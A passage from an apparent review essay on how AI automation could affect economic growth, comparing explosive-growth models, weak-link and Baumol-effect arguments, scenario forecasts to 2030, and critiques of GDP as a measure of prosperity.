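| Output | 9% | 22% | 96% | 3.2 |
| Computing power per dollar | 35% | 44% | 124% | 8 |
| General technology | 1.0% | 1.4% | 4.4% | 1.07 |

Software accelerates first and by far the most. With a β of 1, its growth rate depends only on the stock of chips and doubles when the stock doubles. Output accelerates second, and its growth jumps from about 2% to 9% on the first day because a workforce that grows roughly tenfold a year has just taken over 5% of the economy's tasks. Chips and general technology respond last. AI does only a twentieth of the research in those areas, so AI workers would have to multiply a million-fold to double the research effort.

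"Together" therefore describes the end of the path better than the years before it. In this calculation, output doubles after a little more than three years, and by then software is more than ten million times as efficient as at the start. All four quantities reach infinity on the same date, but in the third year AI research would be advancing very rapidly, the economy would be growing faster than any in history, and medicine or materials would still be progressing at close to their old speed. After four years, general technology has advanced by 7%, compared with about 4% on trend.

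This sequence differs from both previous views. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect broad technological progress to lead and industry to follow, but in this model output grows faster than general technology throughout, because cheap AI labour raises output directly. Erdil and Barnett expect research to speed up last, which fits the last row of the table but not the first. The gap between output growth and technology growth would look smaller in official statistics. The model's general technology excludes AI, but official figures would count much of the gain from better software as TFP, since the same chips would be doing more work.

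AI's effect on output depends on the 5% of production tasks that AI does. Without those tasks, software efficiency would still grow enormously, but output would rise only a little above trend in the first four years because general technology barely improves in that time. Aghion and colleagues made a similar point about an AI that improves only its own reasoning. For output to explode as well, either physical work must be inessential, which they find hard to believe, or the AI must work out how to make physical work far more productive.

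Other simulations have also produced rapid growth without extreme assumptions. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that surges in growth arose more easily in the GATE model than they had expected. Since GATE leaves out research outside AI, its results are mainly evidence for the economic loop.

### When tasks cannot replace each other

Davidson and colleagues use an elasticity of 1 between tasks, higher than Aghion and colleagues preferred. With this elasticity, output can grow without limit as AI workers are added, even if AI does only a small share of tasks. If AI does 5% of production tasks, output is proportional to the number of AI workers raised to the power of 0.03, which is 5% of the 60% labour share. A million times as many AI workers would then raise output by half.

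An elasticity of 0.5 puts a low ceiling on the gains from AI workers. Suppose AI workers can do 5% of tasks and the other 95% still need people. If AI workers and people start out putting the same amount of work into each task, and AI workers then become infinitely abundant, the total amount of work done rises by about 5%. Output rises by about 3% until more capital arrives.

The condition also changes as AI workers multiply. The f in each term is the percentage by which effort rises when the number of AI workers rises by 1%. It equals the share of automated tasks only when the elasticity is 1. When the elasticity is lower, f shrinks as AI workers multiply, because each new one joins tasks that already have plenty of AI workers. If 13% of tasks are automated and the elasticity is 0.5, a tenfold rise in AI workers cuts the effective f from 13% to 1.5%. An economy that was at the threshold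 would fall far below it. Davidson and colleagues call this effect endogenous dampening and regard such bottlenecks as an important part of the economics of AI.

Automation can make up for it by spreading to new tasks, and in an extension of their model Davidson and colleagues find that growth can still explode if it spreads fast enough. The same example shows how fast that is. To keep the effective f at 13%, the share of automated tasks must rise as AI workers multiply:

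| AI workers, as a multiple of the start | Share of tasks that AI must do |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13% |
| 10 | 32% |
| 100 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 83% |

If the AI workforce grows tenfold a year, the automated share of tasks would have to rise from 13% to 83% within three years, both in laboratories and in the rest of the economy. Slower growth in AI workers would allow more time but weaken the explosion that automation was meant to sustain. The elasticity stops mattering only when AI does every task, because no human task is left to limit the total. Every f then equals 1, and the condition holds easily.

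So the 13% threshold depends on tasks substituting for each other unusually well. With an elasticity well below 1, the relevant question is how quickly AI can learn the remaining tasks, which the condition doesn't address. Davidson and colleagues take the pace of automation as given, so their result shows what pace would be sufficient but gives no reason to expect it. One argument for expecting it is that AI systems that grow trillions of times more efficient would surely also learn new tasks. Ord cautions that even unlimited computing power might not help current AI systems with tasks whose results nobody can score reliably, because much recent progress has come from training on tasks whose answers a computer can check.

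### What to make of the infinities

A model in which output becomes infinite at some date, called a singularity, can still describe the years before it, just as exponential growth describes the early spread of bacteria in a dish that will eventually fill up. Nobody expects output to actually become infinite. Ord takes the date of the singularity as the latest date by which some force missing from the equations must have become dominant.

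Ord thinks he can name one such force. In practice, feedback happens in rounds: researchers design a better system, train it, and only then use it to design the next. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. He proves that a singularity requires the generation time to shrink towards zero, fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite period. A fixed minimum length therefore rules out a singularity, however large the improvement in each round. The equations of Davidson and colleagues describe continuous change without rounds, so they cannot show this limit.

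Ord takes an illustration from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. If AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years, and the faster computers then let them do it again in one year, then in six months, and so on, computing speed becomes infinite after four years. But if no round can take less than three months, the first four doublings still take three years and nine months, and after that speed grows exponentially instead of becoming infinite, doubling every three months and so increasing 16-fold each year.

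The minimum time needed varies widely across AI research. Ord suggests seconds for rewriting the software around a model, months for a better way to train one, and decades for a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking method. These minimums matter most for chips, whose low β gives them so much weight in the condition. In the table of growth rates above, computing power per dollar doubles about every seven months by the fourth year, but high-tech factories usually take one to three years to build, so the calculation probably no longer applies by then. That leaves a rise in output growth from 9% to perhaps 20% or 30% over the first two to three years, which would still be unprecedented for a rich country.

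Ord considers such models too cautious in one respect. They measure software progress by efficiency, meaning how many copies of the same AI worker a given chip can run. He calls growth of this kind a labour explosion, because an actual intelligence explosion would also make each worker cleverer. In his view, an AI company could always choose whichever kind of progress was more useful.

Another objection concerns λ. In the rough calculation, the AI research workforce grows by a factor of several hundred trillion in four years, and every doubling counts as equally useful. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this extrapolation implausible, because extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into useful pieces, do them at the same time and combine the results. Epoch AI still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion,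 so the objection mainly affects when that would happen and how much past data can prove.

Aghion and colleagues raise an incentive problem that the later models leave out. A company pays for research because it expects to earn money from an invention before a rival replaces it. Suppose that each innovation needs a first step that machines can do and a second that only people can do. If machines make the first step almost instant, new inventions may displace old ones so quickly that investing in the human step is no longer profitable, and innovation slows down. Governments could pay for the human step, or AI could learn to do it. But Davidson and colleagues assume that research budgets will keep pace with output, and rapid progress might weaken one reason companies have to fund research.

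The claim about small automated shares is the easiest of these to check. If AI did 5% of production tasks and the AI workforce grew tenfold a year, then with an elasticity of 1, annual output growth would rise by about 7 percentage points, before any effect from faster research. At 1% of tasks, it would rise by about 1.4 points, enough to stand out against the usual 2%. Companies would be paying 3% of GDP for AI's work in the first case and 0.6% in the second. If payments reach those levels and growth hardly changes, then either the AI workforce is growing far more slowly than the figures for chips and software suggest, or the tasks that people still do are already holding output back.

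## The view that work machines cannot do will hold growth down

Some economists expect AI to improve very quickly and still expect growth in rich countries to stay below 10% a year. In *AI and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) thinks AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era and may well speed up growth, but only gradually. A desktop computer now holds about 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but its user is nowhere near 100 million times as productive. Jones points out that although computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

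He calls such tasks weak links, because the weakest link in a chain determines how much the chain can carry. In his account, growth speeds up greatly only after machines take over the vast majority of these tasks. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a blog post about the essay, finds strong reasons to believe that AI's effect on growth will stay modest for at least a decade or two.

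### Why fast progress can add little to GDP

The argument begins with Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. By the theorem, when a product becomes cheaper to make, economy-wide productivity rises by the percentage fall in cost multiplied by the product's share of GDP. Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so an AI system that cuts the cost of producing software by 10% raises productivity by about 0.2%. The theorem holds for small changes in a competitive economy.

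Large changes alter the shares themselves. When televisions became cheap, people bought more of them but spent less on them in total. A larger part of their budgets went to health care and child care, where productivity had risen much less. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s. It occurs when the elasticity of substitution is below 1, so that people want more of everything else as one thing becomes abundant.

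The earlier formula for machines and labour also describes an economy with two equal halves and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between their products. If productivity is multiplied by X in the first half and stays the same in the second, output is multiplied by 2X/(X + 1).

| Productivity in the first half | Output | First half's share of spending | Gain in output from a further 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
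| 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.50% |
| 2 | 1.33 | 33% | 0.33% |
| 10 | 1.82 | 9% | 0.09% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 1% | 0.01% |
| Unlimited | 2 | 0% | 0% |

Hulten's theorem holds in every row, but the share of spending keeps shrinking. Using the initial 50% share throughout would give a 3.2-fold rise in output from the tenfold improvement, but the actual rise is 1.8-fold.

In the same example, if productivity in the first half keeps rising by 50% a year, output grows by 20% in the first year, 6% in the fifth and 0.9% in the tenth. So growth can be very fast for a few years despite weak links, but it cannot stay that fast unless machines move on to new tasks.

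These figures also assume that all workers and equipment stay where they are. With unlimited productivity in the first half, hardly anyone would need to work there. If everyone moved to the second half and were as productive as the workers already there, its production would double, and total output would reach four times its initial level instead of twice. Over 15 years, a doubling means growth of 4.7% a year and a quadrupling means 9.7%. The result therefore depends heavily on whether displaced workers can change occupations, for example from accountant to nurse or electrician.

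Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give a general formula for the case in which nobody moves. If work that accounts for a share s of GDP becomes unlimited, and the elasticity between tasks is σ, output rises by a factor of:

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

The next table applies it to software, to all cognitive work (which they put at a third of GDP) and to the two-halves example.

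| Work that becomes unlimited | Gain in GDP, σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.5% | 2% | 6% |
| All cognitive work | 11% | 50% | 238% |
| Half the economy | 19% | 100% | 700% |

A gain of 50% would add about 4 percentage points a year to growth if it arrived over a decade and 2 points if it took two decades. At an elasticity of 0.2, even perfect automation of all office work and thinking would add only about one point a year for a decade, unless displaced workers moved to other tasks.

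### How much automation contributed to past growth

No statistical office records how quickly machines have taken over work, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list 100 to 150 essential tasks in each industry and classify each task, year by year, as done by people or by machines. They call this measurement "heroic". According to the tool's answers, machines did about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, which means they took over nearly 2% of the remaining human tasks each year.

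Jones and Tonetti combined this history with official data on output, wages and capital. They also assumed that firms tend to automate tasks where labour is expensive. They based this assumption on Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines tend to be good at what people find hard, such as long calculations, and bad at what people find easy, such as walking.

Automation concentrates people on fewer tasks, as in Aghion and colleagues' model of research. If 2% of the remaining tasks are automated each year, this alone raises labour-augmenting productivity by 2%/(1 − σ) a year, or 2.5% when the elasticity σ is 0.2. The measured rate since 1950 is 2.4% a year, which leaves −0.1% a year for everything else, including people getting better at their own tasks. Machines improved at their tasks by at least 3 percentage points a year more than people did.

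Jones and Tonetti then asked what would have happened if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, while machines and people kept improving at their historical rates. They found that 87% of TFP growth from 1950 to 2023 would have disappeared. This is an example of Baumol's cost disease, because machines would have become much better at the tasks already automated by 1950, but spending on those tasks would have shrunk almost to nothing. On this account, growth depended on steadily moving more tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly.

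The 87% estimate is fragile. The January 2026 draft gave 134%, which is above 100% because it implied that productivity from other sources had fallen. In that draft, Jones and Tonetti calculated that the share would fall to 45% if the true pace of automation were half of what ChatGPT reported. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a Princeton seminar in February, put automation's share of growth at around half. Automation is important in all of these estimates, but they do not support a precise figure.

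Jones and Tonetti have also lowered the elasticity, from 0.5 in January to 0.2 now, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post that disputes their conclusions. The −0.1% above fits the lower value. Jones and Tonetti give two reasons for a value of 0.5 or less. First, most studies of how easily capital replaces labour find an elasticity of about 0.5. Second, those studies include the effect of firms automating more tasks when labour becomes expensive, so the elasticity between tasks should be even lower.

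The second reason is that as computing power grew enormously, the share of income that firms paid for it rose from 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s but has since fallen to about 3.0%. With an elasticity above 1, the share should have kept rising. The rise in the 1990s also shows that spending on a rapidly improving technology can grow for several years while people find new uses for it, and AI may now be at that stage.

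### The growth paths that Jones and Tonetti simulate

Jones and Tonetti project future growth with a model in which research raises the productivity of machines and people, which leads firms to automate more tasks, including research tasks. In the January draft, they compared three possible futures. Incomes in the model become infinite if machines eventually do every task, or if the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it. If people keep 3% of tasks forever, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve at those tasks.

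For the next 75 years, the three paths look almost the same. Income per person is only 4% above its old trend in 2040 and 19% above it in 2060. When Jones and Tonetti made research 25% more productive from the start, the gain in 2040 rose from 4% to 22%. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, uses the 4% figure to show how far apart the two groups are, and attributes most of the disagreement to their views on weak links.

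Growth explodes in this model because its feedback loop has a strength of 1.40, where anything above 1 is enough. To explain why the explosion takes so long, Jones and Tonetti use a simpler equation with the same strength:

years until income becomes infinite = 1 / ((strength − 1) × initial growth rate)

With initial growth of 1.4% a year, this gives 178 years. The feedback loop that Davidson, Halperin and colleagues simulate is no stronger, at 1.33, but it produces a singularity within six years. Their simulated AI workforce initially grows about tenfold a year, while income in Jones and Tonetti's example initially grows by 1.4%. The two models also use different elasticities, but much of the difference in timing comes from whether they assume the future will resemble recent progress in AI or the past 70 years of the whole economy.

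In the March draft, Jones and Tonetti simulate two possibilities. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation in American business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, where automation has been fast, incomes become infinite around 2060. Bayesian Investor reports that growth on the fastest path reaches 13% a year by 2040. Both simulations include weak links, so weak links keep growth in single digits only if automation also spreads at something like its past pace.

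### Why Moll and Imas expect 4 to 5% a year

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas believe that an explosion in AI capabilities has already begun, but they do not expect the economy to keep pace. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), they consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They think 4 to 5% is a more reasonable baseline, which would still be more than twice the usual American rate.

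They suggest first asking how much richer people will be in 15 years, then converting the answer into a growth rate. Becoming twice as rich in that time requires average growth of 4.7% a year. Average growth of 16.6% a year would make people ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. Because growth would start from about 2%, it would have to rise above these averages later. This is a useful check on growth rates that sound small, but it is not evidence about AI, since nobody has experienced an economy in which machines do most of the work.

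Their main argument is that double-digit growth requires five things to happen together:

- Automation has to spread quickly through the whole economy.
- People have to keep spending heavily on what machines produce.
- Someone has to buy the additional output, and firms have to invest in producing it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy much of the value.
- Technology has to grow explosively because AI automates research.

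The second condition is Baumol's cost disease again. Moll and Imas say that spending could shift from automated products to messy jobs, services that people want from another person, and physical inputs that stay scarce. Jones shares the concern behind the fourth condition. Weak links slow down the benefits of AI but may speed up its dangers, because an attacker can do enormous damage by breaking one link, such as the financial system.

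The conditions do not all matter equally. A shortage of buyers could cause a recession but is less convincing as a limit on growth over a decade. Even *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), a Foundation for American Innovation essay sceptical of explosive growth, treats such shortages as temporary problems that central banks and governments can correct. Explosive economic growth does not seem to require explosive technology growth either, because in Erdil and Besiroglu's calculations, cheap enough AI workers produced it without new inventions. Moll and Imas accept that in a textbook growth model, replacing labour with capital is enough to cause a short-term explosion.

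The first two conditions are therefore the most important. If automation stays slow, or if spending moves quickly to work that machines cannot do, growth will probably stay in single digits whatever happens in research.

Moll and Imas have also bet that American GDP per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. They would win even if growth reached 12%, so the bet tests the most extreme forecasts rather than their own baseline, which they do not call a forecast.

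### Two forecasts from one formula

The size of the assumed inputs can matter more than the choice of model. In 2024, Daron Acemoglu and the team of Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel both used Hulten's theorem to estimate how much AI would raise TFP over ten years. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out their numbers side by side. Both multiply the share of tasks that AI can affect, the part of those tasks that firms can profitably automate, the average saving in cost, and labour's share of the value:

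| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI can affect, as a share of GDP | 20% | 60% |
| Part of these worth automating | 23% | 50% |
| Average saving in cost | 27% | 40% |
| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% |
| Gain in TFP over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

The inputs to the two forecasts each differ by a factor of three or less, but together these differences make one forecast ten times as large as the other. Neither forecast includes any effect of AI on the speed of research or allows for AI learning to do many more tasks during the decade.

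### Three scenarios to 2030

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, apply similar reasoning to three possible futures, to which they assign no probabilities. Jones, one of the main proponents of weak links, thus helped to write a scenario in which growth reaches 15% a year by 2030. The Anthropic Institute published the work as a working paper, and Anthropic's economics team built the model, according to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*. Anthropic sells AI systems and so has an interest in what people expect of them, although the paper gives the authors' views rather than the company's.

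The gains in the table are relative to an economy without AI, in which GDP would grow by 2% a year. Shares of human work are measured by wages.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human work that AI can affect by 2030 | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Part of this for which people use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Human work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Fall in the cost of that work | 26% | 36% | 55% |
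| Part that AI does alone instead of assisting | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Gain in TFP by 2030 | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| Gain in GDP by 2030 | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32% |

In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030. Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults what they expected of AI and put the median answers into the model, which gave a result close to the substantial scenario. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports unemployment in 2030 of 4.6% in the substantial scenario and nearly 12% in the extreme one.

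All three scenarios use an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks, so the weak-link effect is equally strong in each. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that published estimates of this elasticity range from below 1 to above 1. The scenarios differ in how much work AI can do, how widely people use it, how much it saves and how often it replaces workers completely. From mid-2026 to the start of 2030, AI takes over about 2.4% of the remaining human work each year in the substantial scenario and 8.6% in the extreme one. The past rate in Jones and Tonetti's data was about 2%, although they weight tasks differently. So in the extreme scenario, AI alone automates work about four times as fast as all machines did in the past.

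GDP rises more than twice as much as TFP because AI that works alone needs chips and data centres, and in the model investors provide them quickly. The stock of capital rises by 3% for every 1% rise in the price of renting it. Korinek and colleagues concede that five years of saving at historical rates would provide less capital. They chose the higher figure because investors worldwide finance AI hardware and companies can build it in a year or two. If power stations or chip factories take longer to build, the gains in GDP would be smaller.

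The model uses the same ideas production function as earlier sections, but AI affects research only by raising GDP. Research receives a share of GDP, 3.5% in 2024, that rises slowly with or without AI. If AI makes GDP 10% higher than it would have been, research effort is also 10% higher. In the extreme scenario, research effort is therefore about 32% higher in 2030, but technology is only 0.6% higher. If effort stayed that much higher forever, technology would eventually be about 10% higher.

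That last figure follows from a β of 2.86, which is the 3.1 for the US economy converted to labour-augmenting technology and to research effort measured in goods instead of researchers. Diminishing returns are thus almost the same as in MacAskill and Moorhouse's calculation of several centuries of progress in a decade. The results differ because research effort rises by a third here and ten-million-fold in their conservative case.

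The small contribution of research, which Korinek and colleagues describe as surprising, follows largely from how they set up the model. In their model, a laboratory benefits from AI only as much as the rest of the economy does, even if AI can do far more of the laboratory's work. Better technology also does not make AI more capable, and any self-improvement by AI has to be included in the assumed cost savings. Korinek and colleagues therefore call their estimate of the effect on innovation a likely lower bound. The scenarios show what automating ordinary office work could do by 2030, but they cannot show whether automating research would do more.

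### What happens when machines can do the remaining work

People who expect faster growth often accept that bottlenecks exist but think they will soon disappear. Bayesian Investor predicts that robots able to do general physical work as well as a typical person will arrive around 2030. Growth would then exceed 30% a year by 2040, because the remaining limits would be things like energy rather than human labour.

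Both sides can agree that human bottlenecks end when machines do everything, since growth explodes in Jones and Tonetti's model in that case. They disagree about how soon machines could do everything. Jones and Tonetti think people will keep some work for at least several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, teaching a kindergarten class or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor expects machines to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these jobs growth depends on. This forecast rests mainly on AI's rapid improvement at computer tasks and recent progress in robot dexterity, so it depends on physical skills improving as fast as mental ones. Korinek and colleagues assume that robotics will not advance rapidly, and they end their scenarios in 2030 largely for that reason.

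A small amount of remaining human work would not always prevent very fast growth. If machines could do unlimited amounts of 95% of tasks and nobody changed jobs, Jones and Tonetti's formula gives a 20-fold rise in output with an elasticity of 0.5, or 22% a year over 15 years. With an elasticity of 0.2, output would only double over the same period, growing about 5% a year. The elasticity matters a great deal even when machines do nearly everything, and anyone who forecasts explosive growth without considering it has to assume that machines do every task. Both growth rates would be higher if displaced workers took up the remaining tasks.

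Regulation could keep people in some jobs after machines become able to do them. None of these models treats regulation separately. In Jones and Tonetti's model, licensing and safety rules are part of why machines took over only about 2% of human tasks a year, so projecting that rate forward assumes similar rules. In the Anthropic Institute's scenarios, a law that required a doctor to make every diagnosis would reduce the share of work for which people use AI. Forecasts of growth above 30% must assume either that governments permit full automation or that countries that permit it will outgrow the rest.

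Customers may also prefer human service. The Foundation for American Innovation gives the example of coffee. Machines can already pour it, but customers in Washington still paid for baristas who earned $17.47 an hour before tips, compared with an average wage of $2 to $3 an hour in India. As Americans became richer, they could afford to pay people for work a machine could do. Because these customers are paying for a person, better robots would not remove this kind of bottleneck.

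Moll and Imas include such services among their reasons for slower growth. Bayesian Investor allows that professional sport and care for dementia patients might stay human, but argues that industry can expand without them. That may be true of factories and power stations. GDP, however, weights products by what people spend on them. If people spent most of their income on human teachers, carers and performers, the production of machines could double every year while GDP grew slowly. How much they would spend on human services depends on their tastes once machines offer the same services for almost nothing, and wages in coffee shops are weak evidence of those tastes.

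## The view that GDP cannot measure the change

In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, Trammell (2026) disputes the idea that faster GDP growth means greater prosperity, which people usually take for granted when they argue over whether AI will bring growth of 3% or 30% a year. He accepts that GDP works well for the comparisons economists normally make. People in countries with a higher GDP almost always live better, and within one country the years and centuries with a higher GDP are usually the better ones. But he thinks that, of two possible futures for 2046, we should often hope for the one in which GDP grew more slowly.

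If he is right, AI could transform daily life with little change in GDP growth, and a gap between research and the economy might partly come from the limits of GDP as a measure.

### How statisticians calculate real growth

Statisticians cannot add haircuts to computers, so they average growth rates instead. Each good counts in proportion to its share of spending:

growth of real GDP = sum over all goods of (share of spending × growth in quantity)

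If a good accounts for 20% of spending, a 1% rise in its quantity adds 0.2% to real GDP. Statisticians update the spending shares every period and link the growth rates into one series, a method called chain-weighting. They also try to adjust for quality. If this year's phone costs as much as last year's but is twice as good, its quality-adjusted price has halved.

Suppose people spend 2% of their budget on a good whose quality-adjusted price halves every year. If they keep spending 2% on it, its quantity doubles every year. Doubling every year is a continuous growth rate of 69%, so the good adds 0.02 × 69%, or about 1.4 percentage points, to annual growth.

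A good's share of spending rarely stays constant when its price falls this far. If the price halves every year and people buy only 41% more each time, they spend 29% less on the good each year. They spend the savings on other things, and the total effect on growth is still the good's share multiplied by the fall in its price.

| Years since the start | Price | Share of spending | Points added to annual growth |
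|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2% | 1.4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1% | 0.7 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 0.5% | 0.35 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 0.06% | 0.04 |

However cheap the good becomes, it raises GDP by only about 4% in total.

Using the first year's prices throughout would give absurd results. If the quantity of the good doubled every year for ten years and nothing else changed, GDP at the old prices would rise 21-fold, even though people never spent more than 2% of their budget on it. Chain-weighted GDP would rise by 15%. Trammell therefore does not recommend going back to fixed prices. He remarks that if the oceans turned into orange juice, GDP at old prices would rise enormously, but the economy would not have grown in any sense that matters.

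### When the index works

Chain-weighted growth has a clear meaning if everyone has the same unchanging tastes and those tastes are homothetic, meaning that people divide their budgets in the same proportions however rich they are. Someone with twice the income then buys twice as much of everything, and so can be said to consume twice as much. Under these conditions, higher real consumption always means that people are better off, and it does not matter which goods improved first.

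No economy meets these conditions. Trammell points out that Elon Musk spends a smaller share of his budget on basic calories than a starving person does. When spending shares depend on income, the order in which goods improve affects total measured growth, because a good adds more to growth if it improves while people are spending a large share of their budgets on it.

In an interview with Epoch AI, Trammell imagines two versions of the United States that are identical in 1950 and identical again in 2025. In one, the iPhone came out in 1971 and the microwave oven in 2006. Measured growth from 1950 to 2025 can differ between the two versions, even with perfect data. He says that any growth rate could result from some sequence of events, and concludes that real GDP "is not a quantity". His interviewer, Anson Ho, compared real GDP to work in physics, which also depends on the path taken, and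 thought the disagreement was mostly about words.

The claim about "any growth rate" is mathematical, and it allows for very strange histories. Neither the interview nor the essay addresses the empirical question of how much the order of events has changed growth in actual countries.

### Food and string quartets

In Trammell's simplest example, an economy produces only food, and its output grows by 5% a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and once performances are common, their number grows by 1% a year. People can enjoy only so much food in a day. As food becomes abundant, they spend a growing share of their budget on quartets, and GDP growth falls from 5% towards 1%.

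Suppose the share of spending on quartets rises steadily from zero to 100% over forty years. Growth averages about 3% a year, and GDP rises a little more than threefold. Without quartets it would have risen sevenfold. Yet people have the same amount of food either way, and with quartets they also have music. If the quartets then disappeared, measured GDP would be lower still, although people would have the same food as if nobody had ever invented quartets.

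In the interview, Trammell makes a related point using the example of a society that consumes only horses. It is better off with ten horses than with five, and any sensible index would show that its consumption had doubled. With an unlimited number of horses, the index would rise without limit, but a middle-class American would probably still refuse to trade places with someone in that society.

The quartets example depends on the new good growing more slowly than the old one, and many new goods do not. Computer chips are much newer than musical performances and have improved much faster. Trammell gives two reasons why greater variety might still slow measured growth. Makers of a new product produce little of it at first, so they get little practice and may cut costs slowly. Researchers also have to divide their time among more products. If they can improve a single product by 5% a year,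 they can improve each of ten by only 0.5%.

If AI multiplied both research effort and the number of products tenfold, the research effort per product would not change and measured growth would stay the same, although people would have ten times as many products to choose from. But greater variety cannot explain all of the past decline in research productivity, because Bloom and colleagues also found a decline within single products.

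### A queue of goods that become free

In another of Trammell's examples, progress is explosive in every good, but GDP grows at a constant rate. Readers can already have as many digital copies of *The Canterbury Tales* as they want for free, so they spend their money on new books, which are still scarce. Trammell imagines an endless queue of goods like this. Productivity rises ever faster for each good until that good becomes free on a particular date. People then have all they want of it and move on to goods further back in the queue.

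He leaves the unit of time open. If the unit is a century, people buy only goods that are less than a hundred years from becoming free, and his equations give the following figures.

| Years until the good is free | Growth in quantity per year | Weight in spending (average = 1) | Growth × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10.5% | 0.38 | 4% |
| 50 | 2.9% | 1.39 | 4% |
| 10 | 4.3% | 0.92 | 4% |
| 1 | 21.7% | 0.18 | 4% |

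Goods at the back of the queue grow quickly because people have just started buying them. Goods at the front grow quickly because they are almost free, but by then people spend very little on them. The two columns offset each other exactly, so GDP grows by 4% a year forever. The exact match comes from the equations Trammell chose, but Trammell cites evidence that spending on important kinds of goods has historically risen and then fallen as they became more abundant.

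In this example, however, a general acceleration would show up in GDP. If AI made the whole queue move ten times as fast, measured growth would rise to 40% a year. The change would be hidden only if AI also altered the direction of progress, by speeding up the arrival of new goods more than it raised research effort as a whole. Trammell considers this possible. He also regards the opposite case, in which machines do everything people would have done but much sooner, as a powerful argument for very fast GDP growth.

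In Trammell's view, as in Jones and Tonetti's, spending moves away from whatever becomes abundant. Jones and Tonetti expect it to move towards work that machines cannot do, so slow GDP growth means that people gain only slowly. In Trammell's case, it moves towards things that did not exist before, and people may gain a great deal even if GDP grows slowly. Household budgets could help to tell these cases apart, since more spending on teachers and carers would support Jones and Tonetti, while more spending on new inventions would support Trammell. Health care would be hard to classify because it contains a lot of both.

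### Complaints that better data could answer

Most criticism of GDP concerns what it leaves out, such as home cooking, free apps, better weather and leisure. Trammell thinks these omissions can be fixed in principle. Charles Hulten and Leonard Nakamura have proposed a broader measure that includes household production. Erik Brynjolfsson and his co-authors are developing "GDP-B", for which they ask people how much money they would want to give up a product, even a free one.

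With real tastes, even perfect answers to such questions would not make GDP a perfect measure of prosperity, because the problem with the quartets arises even though that example already uses correct counts of both goods. Perfect answers would be enough if everyone had the same homothetic tastes.

### How much growth past statistics missed

Fixable errors can still be large. In the mid-1990s the economist William Nordhaus measured the light from 9 kg of burning wood and from a Roman oil lamp to find out how much light people used to get for their money, as the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters* describes. *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (Nordhaus, 1996) compared the price of light with a traditional price index for lighting. The index had overstated the rise in price since the early nineteenth century by a factor of 900 to 1,600, which is an error of between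 3.5% and 4% a year over about 190 years.

The effect on total growth is much smaller. A middle-class urban household spent about 4% of its income on lighting in 1800 and less than 1% in the 1990s, according to the blog Econlife. Multiplied by these shares, the error comes to about 0.15 percentage points a year at the start and less than 0.04 at the end. If the share fell steadily, correcting the price of light would raise the growth of real income over the whole period by about a fifth. Nordhaus suggests that statisticians may have significantly understated the growth of real wages and output, but that would require similar errors in many other prices.

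Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2018), in *Missing Growth from Creative Destruction*, studied an economy-wide measurement error. When a better product from a new company drives an old one off the market, statisticians often cannot compare the two directly. They assume that the price changed as much as the prices of surviving products. This assumption misses growth if the replacements improved more than the survivors.

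In their illustration, prices rise by 4% for the 80% of products that do not change. Quality-adjusted prices fall by 6% for the 10% that existing producers improve and for the 10% that new producers replace. True inflation is therefore 2%, but statisticians who leave out the replaced products calculate 2.9%. If total spending rises by 4%, they report real growth of 1.1% instead of 2%.

To estimate the error in American data, Aghion and colleagues looked at how quickly surviving businesses lose ground to new ones. Customers would not switch unless the new products were better value, so:

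missing growth = yearly percentage fall in the survivors' market share / (elasticity of substitution − 1)

The elasticity of substitution here is between competing products, which replace each other easily, so it is well above 1. The result depends a good deal on its exact value. If existing producers' market share falls by 1.5% a year, an elasticity of 4 implies 0.5 percentage points of missing growth a year, while an elasticity of 2.5 implies a full point. Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues measured market shares by employment and found that statistics missed about half a percentage point of growth a year from 1983 to 2013, or about a third of measured productivity growth. The published version of their paper (2019) adds that most of the missing growth came from hotels and restaurants, not manufacturing.

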